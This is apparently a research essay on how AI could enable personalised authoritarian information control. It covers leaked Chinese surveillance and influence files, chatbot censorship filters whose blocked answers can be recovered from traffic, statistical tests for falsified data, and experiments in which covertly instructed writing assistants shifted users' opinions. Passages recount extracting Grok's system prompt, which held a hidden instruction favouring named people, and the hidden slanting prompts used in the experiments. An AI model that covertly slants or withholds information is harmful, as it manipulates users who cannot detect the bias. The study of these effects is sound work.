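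A much larger leak came from Geedge Networks, a company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that journalists and rights groups spent almost a year examining 100,000 documents leaked in 2024. In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of material from Geedge and an associated state laboratory appeared online. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* lists source code, work logs and internal messages, and names Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among the customers. By then, several teams had examined the documents, but nobody had carefully analysed the source code.

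The Geedge files included minutes of research meetings. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, found that the company's researchers were exploring how language models could combine people's movements, contacts and browsing into profiles to predict who might become a problem. A controller that wanted to tell each person something different would need similar profiles. In the 2024 papers, the researchers complained of a shortage of advanced chips and turned to simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein add that it is unclear how well any of this works.

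The GoLaxy documents come closest to describing personalised control. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts how a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, of Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages in Chinese from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. The pages describe a system that gathers social media data, builds a psychological profile of a chosen person and then approaches that person through an invented, AI-generated acquaintance who adapts to the replies. The company had files on about 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denied the account. While *The New York Times* was asking the company for comment, Goldstein watched pages disappear from its website, including a section on its government links. Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls the firm.

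The Zhanggong emails recorded work that people had done, whereas much of the GoLaxy material shows what a company wanted customers to believe it could do, which matters when judging how far automation has gone. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that the fake accounts researchers identified in the GoLaxy files were at an early stage, and that fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing. The commercial products it examines still rely on human commenters, with software that assigns them tasks, gives them talking points and grades them. On censorship, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites an analysis of the Geedge files in which AI flags suspicious users and traffic, but human analysts still review the alerts and decide what to do.

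### Fewer people to leak, and other things that can

If AI replaced those people, insider leaks should become rarer. Suppose each of a regime's workers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something important in any year, independently of the others. With 50,000 workers, there would be five leaks a year on average, and a year without any would be very unlikely. With 50 workers, the chance of a leak would be 0.5 percent a year and less than 10 percent over 20 years. The controller could also choose the 50 more carefully and pay them better.

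Nobody has measured the real rate, and information also gets out without an informant. Hofer found the classification data on a server that someone had left open. Thousands of Chinese government offices buy monitoring services from competing firms, so Ohlberg could do much of her research with company websites, public procurement records and app stores. A controller that built everything itself would leave none of these commercial traces.

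An automated regime might leak less often, but each leak might reveal more. The Zhanggong emails covered one district out of 2,862, and King and colleagues needed several stages of inference to draw conclusions about the whole country. By contrast, a single system prompt can govern the answers every user receives. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to display its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI executive, confirmed that the instruction was genuine, blamed an employee who he said had added it without approval, and said that the company had removed it.

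That order was easy to interpret because it named the people it protected. A more capable system would need only a general aim, such as keeping the district calm, and could work out what to tell each person. A leaked copy of that instruction would show that a policy existed, but someone would need the logs of residents' conversations with the system to learn that the nurse was told about a failed tank and her neighbour about an electrical fault.

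Logs have already exposed one operation, although they belonged to a company that had no part in it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. According to OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, the same user later came back for help polishing a status report on what appeared to be that campaign. The reports described work by hundreds of people using thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI could read all this only because the user did the paperwork with a foreign assistant instead of one of the local models. If the controller also runs the assistants, it holds the logs that could expose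 it, as well as the logs of anyone thinking of leaking them.

Some chatbots leak the censored text. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, asked five Chinese services 80 sensitive questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese, repeating each question five times. They decrypted the traffic between the services and their browser. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen who the leader of China was, the company's server sent their computer a sentence naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content. Baidu's service sometimes sent a complete answer but displayed at most a word or two of it.

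This happens because the services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, while a separate filter checks the text. By the time the filter blocks the answer, most of it may have arrived. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the answers that the filter cut off were on average nearly as long as ordinary ones. For these answers, a published original does exist, though only briefly and only on the user's machine, and a user with the right skills can save it. The traffic also contains codes that show whether the filter stopped the answer or the model refused, which may look the same on the screen.

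A controller could close this leak by holding back each answer until the filter had finished, which would cause a short delay. When a service blocked the question before the model started writing, as all five sometimes did, there was no hidden answer to find. There is also none if the developer has trained the model to leave the subject out.

The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could also leak. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power could put millions of questions to the model without the controller noticing. They could pose as different users, such as a nurse and her neighbour, and compare the replies. But the weights would not include the system prompt or the live service's notes on each user, so an investigator would have to guess these or obtain them separately.

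Leaks have also become harder to authenticate. King and colleagues argued that the Zhanggong archive was too large and complicated to forge by hand, but a language model could now write a few thousand dull office emails in an afternoon. Their other argument is stronger. They checked the people, phone numbers, accounts and individual posts mentioned in the emails against outside sources, and everything matched. People living under tight information control might be unable to repeat such a check, and they could not rely on their AI assistants to do it for them.

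### Light seen from orbit

Records of the physical world can contradict a controller's account even if nobody betrays it. They provide a second source, and according to the mathematical work on auditing, some kinds of manipulation cannot be exposed without one.

Economic growth suits this kind of test because governments calculate their own figures and want them to be high. Satellites have recorded the brightness of the earth at night for decades. As an economy grows, people light more streets, shops and factories, so brightness tends to rise with output. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martínez (2022) compared brightness with official growth figures for most of the world's countries between 1992 and 2013.

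Suppose that when night-time light increases by 10 percent, democracies report on average 3 percent more output and autocracies report 4 percent more. If light and real output are related in the same way in both groups, and the democracies report honestly, then real output in the autocracies has also grown by 3 percent, and they have overstated their growth by a third. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35 percent.

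This comparison assumes that light and economic output are related in the same way in autocracies as elsewhere. Autocracies might instead have more mines or oil fields, which produce a lot of output for the light they use. Martínez allowed for many differences of this kind and still found the gap. Very poor countries qualify for cheap loans from a branch of the World Bank, and they risk losing them if they report too much income. The gap was absent while countries qualified and appeared once they no longer did. It was also concentrated in the parts of national accounts that rely on government information, such as public spending. Exaggeration would explain both patterns, but differences in geology would not.

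The result describes a group of countries over many years, so it can't show that any one government invented any one figure. Light readings are noisy, and a city that changes its street lamps may look brighter or dimmer from space even if its economy hasn't changed. The test also works only on claims about events that leave traces visible from above. Satellite images might confirm that the paint factory burned, but they could not show the number of injured or the notice about Thursday's gathering.

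### Deaths above the usual number

A government can make an epidemic look mild by attributing deaths to other causes, but hiding the deaths themselves is harder, because families need death certificates to bury their relatives, inherit their property and stop their pensions. Researchers therefore calculate excess deaths by subtracting the number of deaths expected in a normal year from the number recorded from all causes.

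A hypothetical town records 980, 1,010, 990, 1,020 and 1,000 deaths in the five years before an epidemic. The average is 1,000, and no year differs from it by more than 20. In the year of the epidemic, the town registers 1,300 deaths, but its officials report only 60 from the disease. The 300 excess deaths are five times the official toll and far too many to be a normal fluctuation.

Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic with the World Mortality Dataset*, compared excess deaths with official Covid tolls in 103 countries and territories. Many had counted their Covid deaths accurately. In Russia the excess was more than four times the official toll, and in Tajikistan it was about 100 times. Both Russian numbers came from the state. Its statistical agency kept publishing total deaths each month while the authorities in charge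 of the epidemic announced much lower Covid figures. People could find the discrepancy by doing simple arithmetic on published state figures, without a leak or a foreign source.

We can't tell from subtraction alone why the numbers differ. A country with too few tests will miss Covid deaths even if it reports honestly. A heatwave or postponed operations may have caused some of the extra deaths, while lockdowns may have prevented some road deaths. A wide gap is more suspicious in a country with plenty of tests and a well-run health service, but that is a judgement about the country and not part of the calculation.

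The method also needs a death register that the controller has not tampered with. After China abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, officials reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the first five weeks. In July 2023 Zhejiang's provincial government published its routine cremation figures, which showed about 171,000 cremations in the first quarter of that year, some 70 percent more than a year earlier. The figures soon disappeared from its website.

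*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) relied on obituaries from three Chinese universities and Baidu search data because no usable national register was available. It estimated about 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. The estimate is also limited because retired professors are not typical of the population. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the official count, although the two cover somewhat different periods and the official count left out deaths at home.

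An excess of deaths is much harder to notice from personal experience. Suppose the nurse usually hears of four deaths a year among people she knows, and this year she hears of six. She would hear of six or more by chance in about one year in five. If a thousand people pooled their counts and found 6,000 deaths where they expected 4,000, they would have strong evidence, provided their circles did not overlap much. But they would need a way to pool the counts, and if they used their assistants, the controller could interfere with the total. A crematorium worker is better placed because one workplace already receives the dead from a whole town.

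### Numbers that are too regular

The third test looks for signs of invention in the official figures themselves, so it needs no outside record. If deaths happen independently of each other, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is the size of a typical fluctuation, so the daily count in a town that averages 100 deaths a day should typically be about 10 above or below that average. Counts during an epidemic usually vary more than this, because infections come in clusters and offices catch up after weekends, so counts that vary much less are hard to explain.

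Suppose the town reports 100, 98, 101, 99, 100, 102 and 100 deaths over a week. The average is 100, but the variance is about 1.7. If deaths followed a Poisson process, the variance should be about 100, and a week this regular would occur about once in 50,000 weeks. Someone who searched 200 countries over 100 weeks would check 20,000 weeks and might find one this regular by chance, but a run of them from the same country would not be a fluke.

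Kobak (2022), in *Underdispersion*, applied this reasoning to reported Covid figures and found suspiciously smooth counts in several countries, including Russia. These countries' reported death tolls were often also far below their excess deaths. The two tests rely on different information, so their agreement makes an innocent explanation less likely.

Smooth figures can also have innocent explanations. A laboratory that can process only 100 samples a day will report about 100 results a day however fast the disease is spreading, and an office that works through a backlog at a steady pace will produce similarly smooth figures. The test also can't recover the true number, or even show whether officials understated or overstated it.

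Checking whether published death counts fluctuate as much as real ones would works best against people who invent numbers carelessly, but it can also catch some who scale down real numbers. Suppose that 500 people die each day, with a typical fluctuation of about 22, and that an official divides every daily total by five before publishing it. The published figures average 100 but fluctuate by only about 4.5, less than half the 10 expected for that average. A program could avoid this mistake by going through the deaths one at a time and discarding each with a probability of four fifths. The published counts would again average 100, but with a typical fluctuation of 10, exactly as if 100 people a day were dying. Someone would have to count certificates, cremations or graves to find the other 400.

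## Studies of whether people notice censorship and slanted AI

Evidence of control is of little use to people who don't look for it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether students in Beijing would look once they had uncensored internet access. Starting in late 2015, they gave students a free tool to bypass the Great Firewall and recorded which foreign sites they visited. Beforehand, fewer than 1 percent of the students said they were unaware of internet censorship in China, but they disagreed widely about how much it kept from them.

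### Free access to news that few students read

The researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates from two universities, most of them from one of the best in the country. They set aside 331 who already used a tool of this kind and divided the rest at random. One group of 963 students received an 18-month subscription to a fast service that normally cost $25 a month. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself. The researchers also encouraged 650 of these students to read foreign news. The other 513 got no tool.

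Only 55 percent of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it. Ignored messages alone don't explain this, because the researchers gave 100 students a free account with a Chinese video service at the same time, and 86 percent activated it within a week. Students who actively used the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news sites. They may have seen political news on Twitter or Facebook, where encryption hid the pages they viewed, but their total time on foreign sites did not rise in weeks with more sensitive news.

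Chen and Yang found little sign that fear of punishment was the explanation. The students knew that the service logged their browsing, and most of them still used it at least once to look at pornography. The researchers also checked whether students hid their political opinions. They asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and also asked how many of four harmless statements they agreed with. The other half saw the trust statement mixed in with those four and reported only how many of the five they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one student thought of the government. If the averages were 2.0 for four statements and 2.3 for five, about 30 percent of students would agree with the extra one. The indirect method showed that 69.7 percent lacked complete trust in the government, compared with 68.9 percent when asked directly, so the students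 seem to have answered frankly.

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, newsletters introduced foreign news sites, with a note that they often covered sensitive events differently from Chinese ones. Students did not respond. During the next two months, the researchers ran four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. Among those who had activated the tool, time on the site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

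Students in the encouraged group kept reading after the payments stopped. In the week when news broke of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that Chinese media did not cover, they spent 157 percent more time on the site than usual. At the end of the study, about 23 percent of them paid to renew the tool, while fewer than 1 percent of the students who had never had it bought a subscription.

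Chen and Yang think that the students had underestimated what they were missing. Before the study, they asked students how much more they would learn about an event from a foreign outlet after reading a Chinese report of it. Students who already used a circumvention tool expected to learn more than those who did not, and the encouraged students raised their estimates after months of reading. Chen and Yang compare the problem to choosing between slot machines, where a gambler who wrongly believes that a machine pays badly never plays it and so never finds out. Habit could also explain why the students kept reading, though habit alone would not explain why they changed their minds about the outlets.

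Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." But the newsletters had already told students where to look, and students still had to be paid to visit.

### What the readers learned

By the end, encouraged students correctly answered an average of 0.9 more of seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had censored, but did no better on events those media had covered. They were also more likely to have heard of past protests. Almost nobody claimed to know of a "Tomorrow Revolution" that the researchers had made up to catch students who were bluffing. The encouraged students' trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than that of students without exposure to foreign news. They were no more likely to report protesting, but 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate study abroad.

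The encouraged students' forecasts did not always improve. On average, they guessed that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at 3,046, about 317 points lower than the other students did. It closed at 3,307, closer to the others' average guess. The encouraged students also became too optimistic about American growth. The *New York Times* was an independent reference, but it chooses which stories to cover, and its readers may have come away with too gloomy a picture of China.

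News of censored events did not spread far among students. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model of the whole student population. In the model, giving many more students free access left most students uninformed, while giving everyone both access and encouragement informed nearly all of them. Chen and Yang included only what roommates pass on, so the model may understate how much news spreads, and they assumed that the government does nothing in response.

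### Friction, and why visible censorship provokes people

Margaret Roberts, who worked with King and Pan on the studies of deleted posts, has a broader explanation for results like these. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts 2014) distinguishes three methods of control. Fear relies on punishment, friction makes information slower or harder to reach, and flooding distracts people with other content. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, a discussion with Farrell about her later book, Roberts said that friction and flooding steer people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious.

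UCI Law's *Fear or Friction?*, a research summary, reports that small inconveniences people do not recognise as censorship, such as a slow connection, effectively keep information from large groups. Censorship that people notice often backfires by damaging the government's legitimacy and prompting people to look for the missing information.

Visible censorship can make people angry or curious, because a ban suggests there is something worth hiding. It can also interrupt something they do every day, which gives them a practical reason to get around it even if they have no interest in politics.

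If Roberts is right, people should react when information control is imposed suddenly or when a source they already use contradicts the official account, but otherwise they should seldom look for uncensored information. The students' behaviour fits the last prediction. Their firewall had not changed, and they ignored the foreign press until someone paid them to read it.

### The day Instagram stopped working

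On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied the effect of the block using Instagram posts tagged with a location. After the block, anyone posting from mainland China had to use a VPN. In the researchers' sample, the average number of people posting from the mainland each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53 percent stayed.

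Many of them seem to have got a VPN to do this. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September to the sixth the next day. New Twitter accounts from the mainland increased by more than 600 percent, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009.

The protests probably did not draw these people to Twitter. The protests had been going on for three days without a similar jump in Twitter use. Use also did not jump in Hong Kong, where people had more reason to follow the news but could still open Instagram. Nearly 80 percent of the first accounts the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, which also suggests a different motive.

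On their first day, the new users rarely mentioned politics in Hong Kong, but by the second day they mentioned it about as often as established Twitter users in China. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The Wikipedia figures cover readers worldwide, so they are weaker evidence about the mainland than the Twitter posts are.

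Instagram lost almost half its users, so the ban probably hadn't made it more attractive. Hobbs and Roberts therefore attribute the rush for VPNs to habit; the people who stayed on Instagram had been its busiest users. The researchers call the result a "gateway effect" because a tool that people get for one site gives them access to all the other blocked sites. They expect the effect when a block is sudden, the lost service has no good substitute and people are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. Unlike Instagram, Google was slowed down by the government for about four years before being blocked completely in 2014, possibly to wean people off it.

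The study is good evidence of what people do when they lose something they use, but weaker evidence of whether they would notice a controller interfering with something that still works. The Instagram block was obvious because photographs stopped loading. If the government had left the app running and removed only the pictures from Hong Kong, someone who followed pop stars would have seen no change to react to.

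### East Germans who watched two versions of the news

In 1989, East German state television was hiding the extent of an emigration crisis. Many viewers could tell because they also watched West German channels. Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests* explains that access to these channels depended mostly on where people lived, because hills and distance largely cut off parts of the north-east and the Dresden district.

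Gläßel and Paula (2020), in *Sometimes Less Is More*, used this accident of geography. They collected 17,551 ratings of state media from weekly surveys and matched them with daily records of what West German news showed. This let them compare viewers in places with and without Western reception as Western coverage changed from week to week.

Suppose approval of the state news fell by 5 points around Dresden and by 20 points where people could watch Western channels. Discontent with the economy would have lowered approval in both places, and any lasting difference between the regions would have existed before the crisis. The additional 15-point fall would therefore suggest that Western reports had exposed the state's version. Gläßel and Paula found this kind of reaction among people with access to Western news, who strongly disapproved of the blatant censorship on the state news.

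Surveys taken in a dictatorship may be unreliable, and the German civic education agency bpb considers the methods of East German audience research questionable. A distortion that affected every region equally would cancel out when regions are compared. But people who watched Western television may also have been more willing to tell an interviewer what they thought, which would bias the comparison.

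These viewers already had another source when the crisis began. Among East Germans questioned after moving to the West in 1984, 85 percent had watched Western news and only 14 percent the state's main news programme, according to bpb. Emigrants were probably more interested in Western news than the people who stayed, but the figures still suggest that many East Germans regularly watched it. The students in Beijing had no such habit until the quizzes led them to form one.

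### Evidence that does not fit

Access to a second source does not always turn people against a regime. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), which Chen and Yang cite as an exception to their own result, found that East Germans who watched Western television became more supportive of their government, possibly because they watched a lot of entertainment, which made life in the East more bearable. Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2020) found the opposite in survey data, where access to Western television was associated with lower loyalty to the regime. The studies disagree about general attitudes over long periods. Even if Western television made people more content in an ordinary year, it could still have exposed a lie in the autumn of 1989.

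People also look for censored information when they urgently need to know something, even if nothing new has been blocked. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argue in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that a crisis makes people follow the news closely, which can lead them to sensitive material unrelated to the crisis. The Economist's *Covid-19 inspired people to circumvent censorship in China* reports that VPN downloads and searches for politically sensitive content jumped when Wuhan locked down in January 2020. In Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts names both crises and sudden censorship as the "Achilles heel" of friction.

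A minority of people look for censored information even in quiet times. At the more prestigious of the two Beijing universities, 22 percent of the students in the study used a circumvention tool before it began, without being paid to. They came from richer and better-connected families than the other students. Across China, only about 3 percent of internet users regularly bought such tools. A few curious people may be enough to discover what a regime hides, but the weak effect on roommates suggests that their discoveries can go a long time without spreading.

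These studies also share a bias. Researchers can record reactions only to censorship they know about, so the evidence leaves out cases that neither they nor the public noticed.

After the paint factory explosion, the retired nurse would be more likely than usual to look for other reports, because she would want to know whether the smoke was dangerous. A quick, calm answer from her assistant might satisfy her before she looked. If the assistant suddenly stopped working, she would have the same practical reason to look elsewhere as the Instagram users had, so a controller would do better to keep it running and change only its answers.

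Personal control could also avoid the contradictions that East German television faced. The state broadcaster had to broadcast the same news in Dresden, where few people could check it, and in East Berlin, where most could. An assistant that knew which households received Western channels could have told those households the truth and lied only to the others. People in Dresden could then have discovered the lie only by comparing accounts with people who had been told the truth, such as relatives in Berlin.

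### Writing with a slanted assistant

Experiments with slanted AI come closer to this situation, because no service stops working and participants see no second source that contradicts the first. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in grey text that they could accept a word at a time.

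The software inserted a hidden instruction to the model before each person's text. For one group, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for another, why it is bad. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model still followed the writer, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. After that, 86 percent of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

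The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed. Those whose version favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of unaided writers. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the unaided group to a position above about 58 percent of it. Laziness explains only part of the effect on the writing. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the assistant also influenced people who took four to six minutes over their posts.

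Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 percent denied that the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" when the suggestions supported their opinion, compared with 30 percent when the suggestions opposed it. Most participants also thought that the assistant had not changed their argument.

These percentages are not quite detection rates, because nobody in the experiment used a balanced assistant and we don't know how many people would have called one slanted. If 8 percent would have, most of the 10 percent were false alarms. The question also combined two judgements, and someone might find a one-sided argument reasonable. The difference between the two groups is more informative, since the assistants were equally slanted in both. It suggests that people are better at noticing that a machine disagrees with them than at noticing that it is one-sided. A controller that wanted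 to change people's minds would have to disagree with them at some point, so it would be noticed more often than one that only wanted to keep their existing opinions in place.

Missing facts may be harder to notice than slanted suggestions, which at least appear on the screen. Chen and Yang cite an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which people drew conclusions from the information they had and neglected what was absent. If the answer the nurse gets leaves out the families' gathering on Thursday, she has no slanted sentence to notice.

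### Warnings that did not help

Several of the same researchers have since repeated the work with newer models. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the view the suggestions favoured than those who wrote unaided.

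Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect, so new arguments cannot fully explain the assistant's influence. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30 percent of people with the assistant who accepted none of its words. The assistant may have made certain arguments come to mind more easily while people were writing, but the experiments were not designed to determine how it worked.

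In the 2023 study, people reported their earlier opinions only after they had finished writing. To correct this weakness, the researchers in the second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with GPT-4 supplying the slanted suggestions. Opinions moved toward the assistant's side, but not in the control group. Most people again judged the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

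The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they began and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci said the team had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

A reader warned about a misleading headline can reject its particular claim, but someone told that an assistant leans to one side still has to work out how far it has moved their own opinion, with no record of what they thought before. Similarly, the students in Beijing knew about the censorship before the study, but their beliefs still changed when they read what it had kept from them. In both cases, knowing about the control did not cancel its effect. The experiment does not account for people who stop using the assistant after a warning, which they can do outside a laboratory if another one is available.

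Even that response may be less common than it sounds. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write political opinions with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the texts without knowing which were written with AI. Writers came across as more opinionated, more competent, more positive and from more privileged backgrounds when they had AI help. Many writers objected when they learned about these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text. When the researchers trained a model to reduce the distortions that people disliked, writers were less willing to accept its text.

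Distortions like these could affect people who check their views against each other. In a further test with 8,798 readers, Röttger and colleagues found that people trusted AI-assisted writers more, and that the more the AI distorted the writing, the more persuasive it was. If the nurse uses her assistant to write to her neighbour about the smoke, the neighbour may misjudge how worried she is, a problem they would avoid by talking in person.

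### From minutes of use to years

Participants in the 2023 experiment spent about six minutes on the whole task. Dolan notes that the newer study also measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. The answer matters a great deal, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each week of use moves a person's opinion by an amount s, and that a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next week. Over time, the total shift approaches:

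s / (1 − r)

If each week's exposure adds a shift (s) of 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and half of the accumulated shift survives to the next week (r = 0.5), the total levels off at 0.2 points. If 90 percent survives, the total approaches a full point. A single-session experiment can estimate s but not r.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence on repetition.

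Participants in that study judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy overall. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. Over 300 rounds, they switched about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Working with the biased AI also made their own judgements more biased. Three hundred rounds is still a short time, and people may hold on to an opinion about the death penalty more firmly than to an impression of faces.

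Long use also gives people more chances to notice. If a user had a 1 percent chance of spotting the slant in each answer, independently of the others, about 95 percent of users would have spotted it at least once after 300 answers. But the chances are probably not independent. An attentive tenth of users might notice repeatedly while the rest never do, and then no more people would have noticed the slant after 300 answers than after ten. The existing experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because researchers asked each person only once.

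Over years of use, people can see events contradict a slanted assistant, such as when a factory it called safe explodes. A six-minute experiment is too short for that to happen. On the other hand, the participants went home to friends and newspapers that the assistant had not influenced. Under an information control regime, their friends would be using it too, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

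Differences in television exposure may have effects that outlast them. Friehe and colleagues found that in the decade after German reunification, when everyone could watch the same channels, places that had received Western television before 1990 gave fewer votes to extremist parties. They could make this comparison because part of East Germany, including the Dresden area, had been out of range. If everyone in a country used the same controller's AI assistants, researchers there would have no unexposed group to compare with the rest.

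Researchers could create a comparison group by giving some people a slanted assistant for several years, but they would struggle to justify that to an ethics committee. Lifting existing controls for some people would be easier to defend. Chen and Yang did this by lifting censorship for some students and leaving it in place for others. A similar study could offer people who depend on a controlled assistant free use of an outside one, and pay them at first to ask it questions, but the controller would have to tolerate the study. Chen and Yang stopped recruiting early at the second university in Beijing after coming under severe political pressure.

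## Theory and simulation: what a personalised, AI-run regime would look like

No AI-run regime exists yet, so descriptions of one have to come from theory, computer models and the record of older regimes. Political scientists have studied rulers who stay in power mainly by managing information, and these rulers have a strong motive to hide how they do it.

### Rulers who need to look competent

Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many twentieth-century dictators killed or jailed opponents in large numbers and made sure everybody knew, while newer ones, such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, relied more on persuading people that they governed well. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62 percent of those who came to power in the 1980s presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who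 came to power in the 2000s.

These rulers also disguise their censorship. Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew won over shareholders in the main media companies, and the newspapers' own boards then censored the coverage. In Peru, Fujimori's intelligence chief paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant theirs.

*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal model in which ordinary people can't directly observe whether their ruler is competent. They judge from their living standards, from propaganda and from what an informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. The ruler can censor the elite or buy its silence, but this uses money he could otherwise spend on raising living standards.

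An invented example shows why the censorship has to stay hidden. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that their ruler is incompetent. Under an incompetent ruler, a scandal occurs in 80 percent of years, and under a competent one it never does. If people believe that the press is free, then after a year without a scandal they should conclude:

P(incompetent | no scandal) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

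People who know that a censor removes every scandal learn nothing from silence, so their estimate of the chance that the ruler is bad stays at 50 percent. For someone who thinks a censor and a free press are equally likely, it falls to 37.5 percent. Silence therefore helps a bad ruler only to the extent that people think they would have heard bad news. Real people reason less consistently. The students in Beijing knew about the censorship and still underestimated what it kept from them, so a ruler may benefit from censorship even after people know it exists.

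Guriev and Treisman looked for a difference in awareness in the Gallup World Poll, which interviewed about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They used people who had completed higher education as a proxy for the informed elite. In countries with a free press, this group and everyone else were equally likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom. As actual press freedom fell, the educated became less likely than others to say so, by almost 8 percentage points at most. The direction of this gap fits the theory, but the gap is modest and doesn't show how many people in either group were right.

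Members of the elite are the weak point of such a regime because they see the ruler's failures firsthand and can tell others. If people got their news through a controlled assistant, the controller could remove the elite's reports before they reached readers, without bribing an editor. The doctors who treated the paint factory's workers would still know how many they had treated, but they would have trouble telling the whole town.

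### Knowing without saying so

People who see through the official account may also keep quiet about it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification. In his model, people choose a side in public by weighing the rewards and punishments for taking it against the discomfort of pretending. Let x be a person's private view, from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition), and let S be the share of people they expect to support the opposition openly. They side with the opposition when:

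F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the social reward for supporting the opposition, and f is the social reward for supporting the government. Each grows with the number of people already on that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest about one's own view. Someone who privately detests the government will still support it in public if S is low enough.

Small changes can then have very large effects. Suppose 100 families near the factory want to protest. One will go to the town hall whatever happens, another will go if at least one family is already there, another if at least two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 turn up. Now suppose the family that was waiting for one other decides to wait for two. Only the first family turns up, although just one family has changed its mind.

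Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions take well-informed people by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged Iran stable and the Shah secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive it. Kuran chose revolutions known to have surprised people, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

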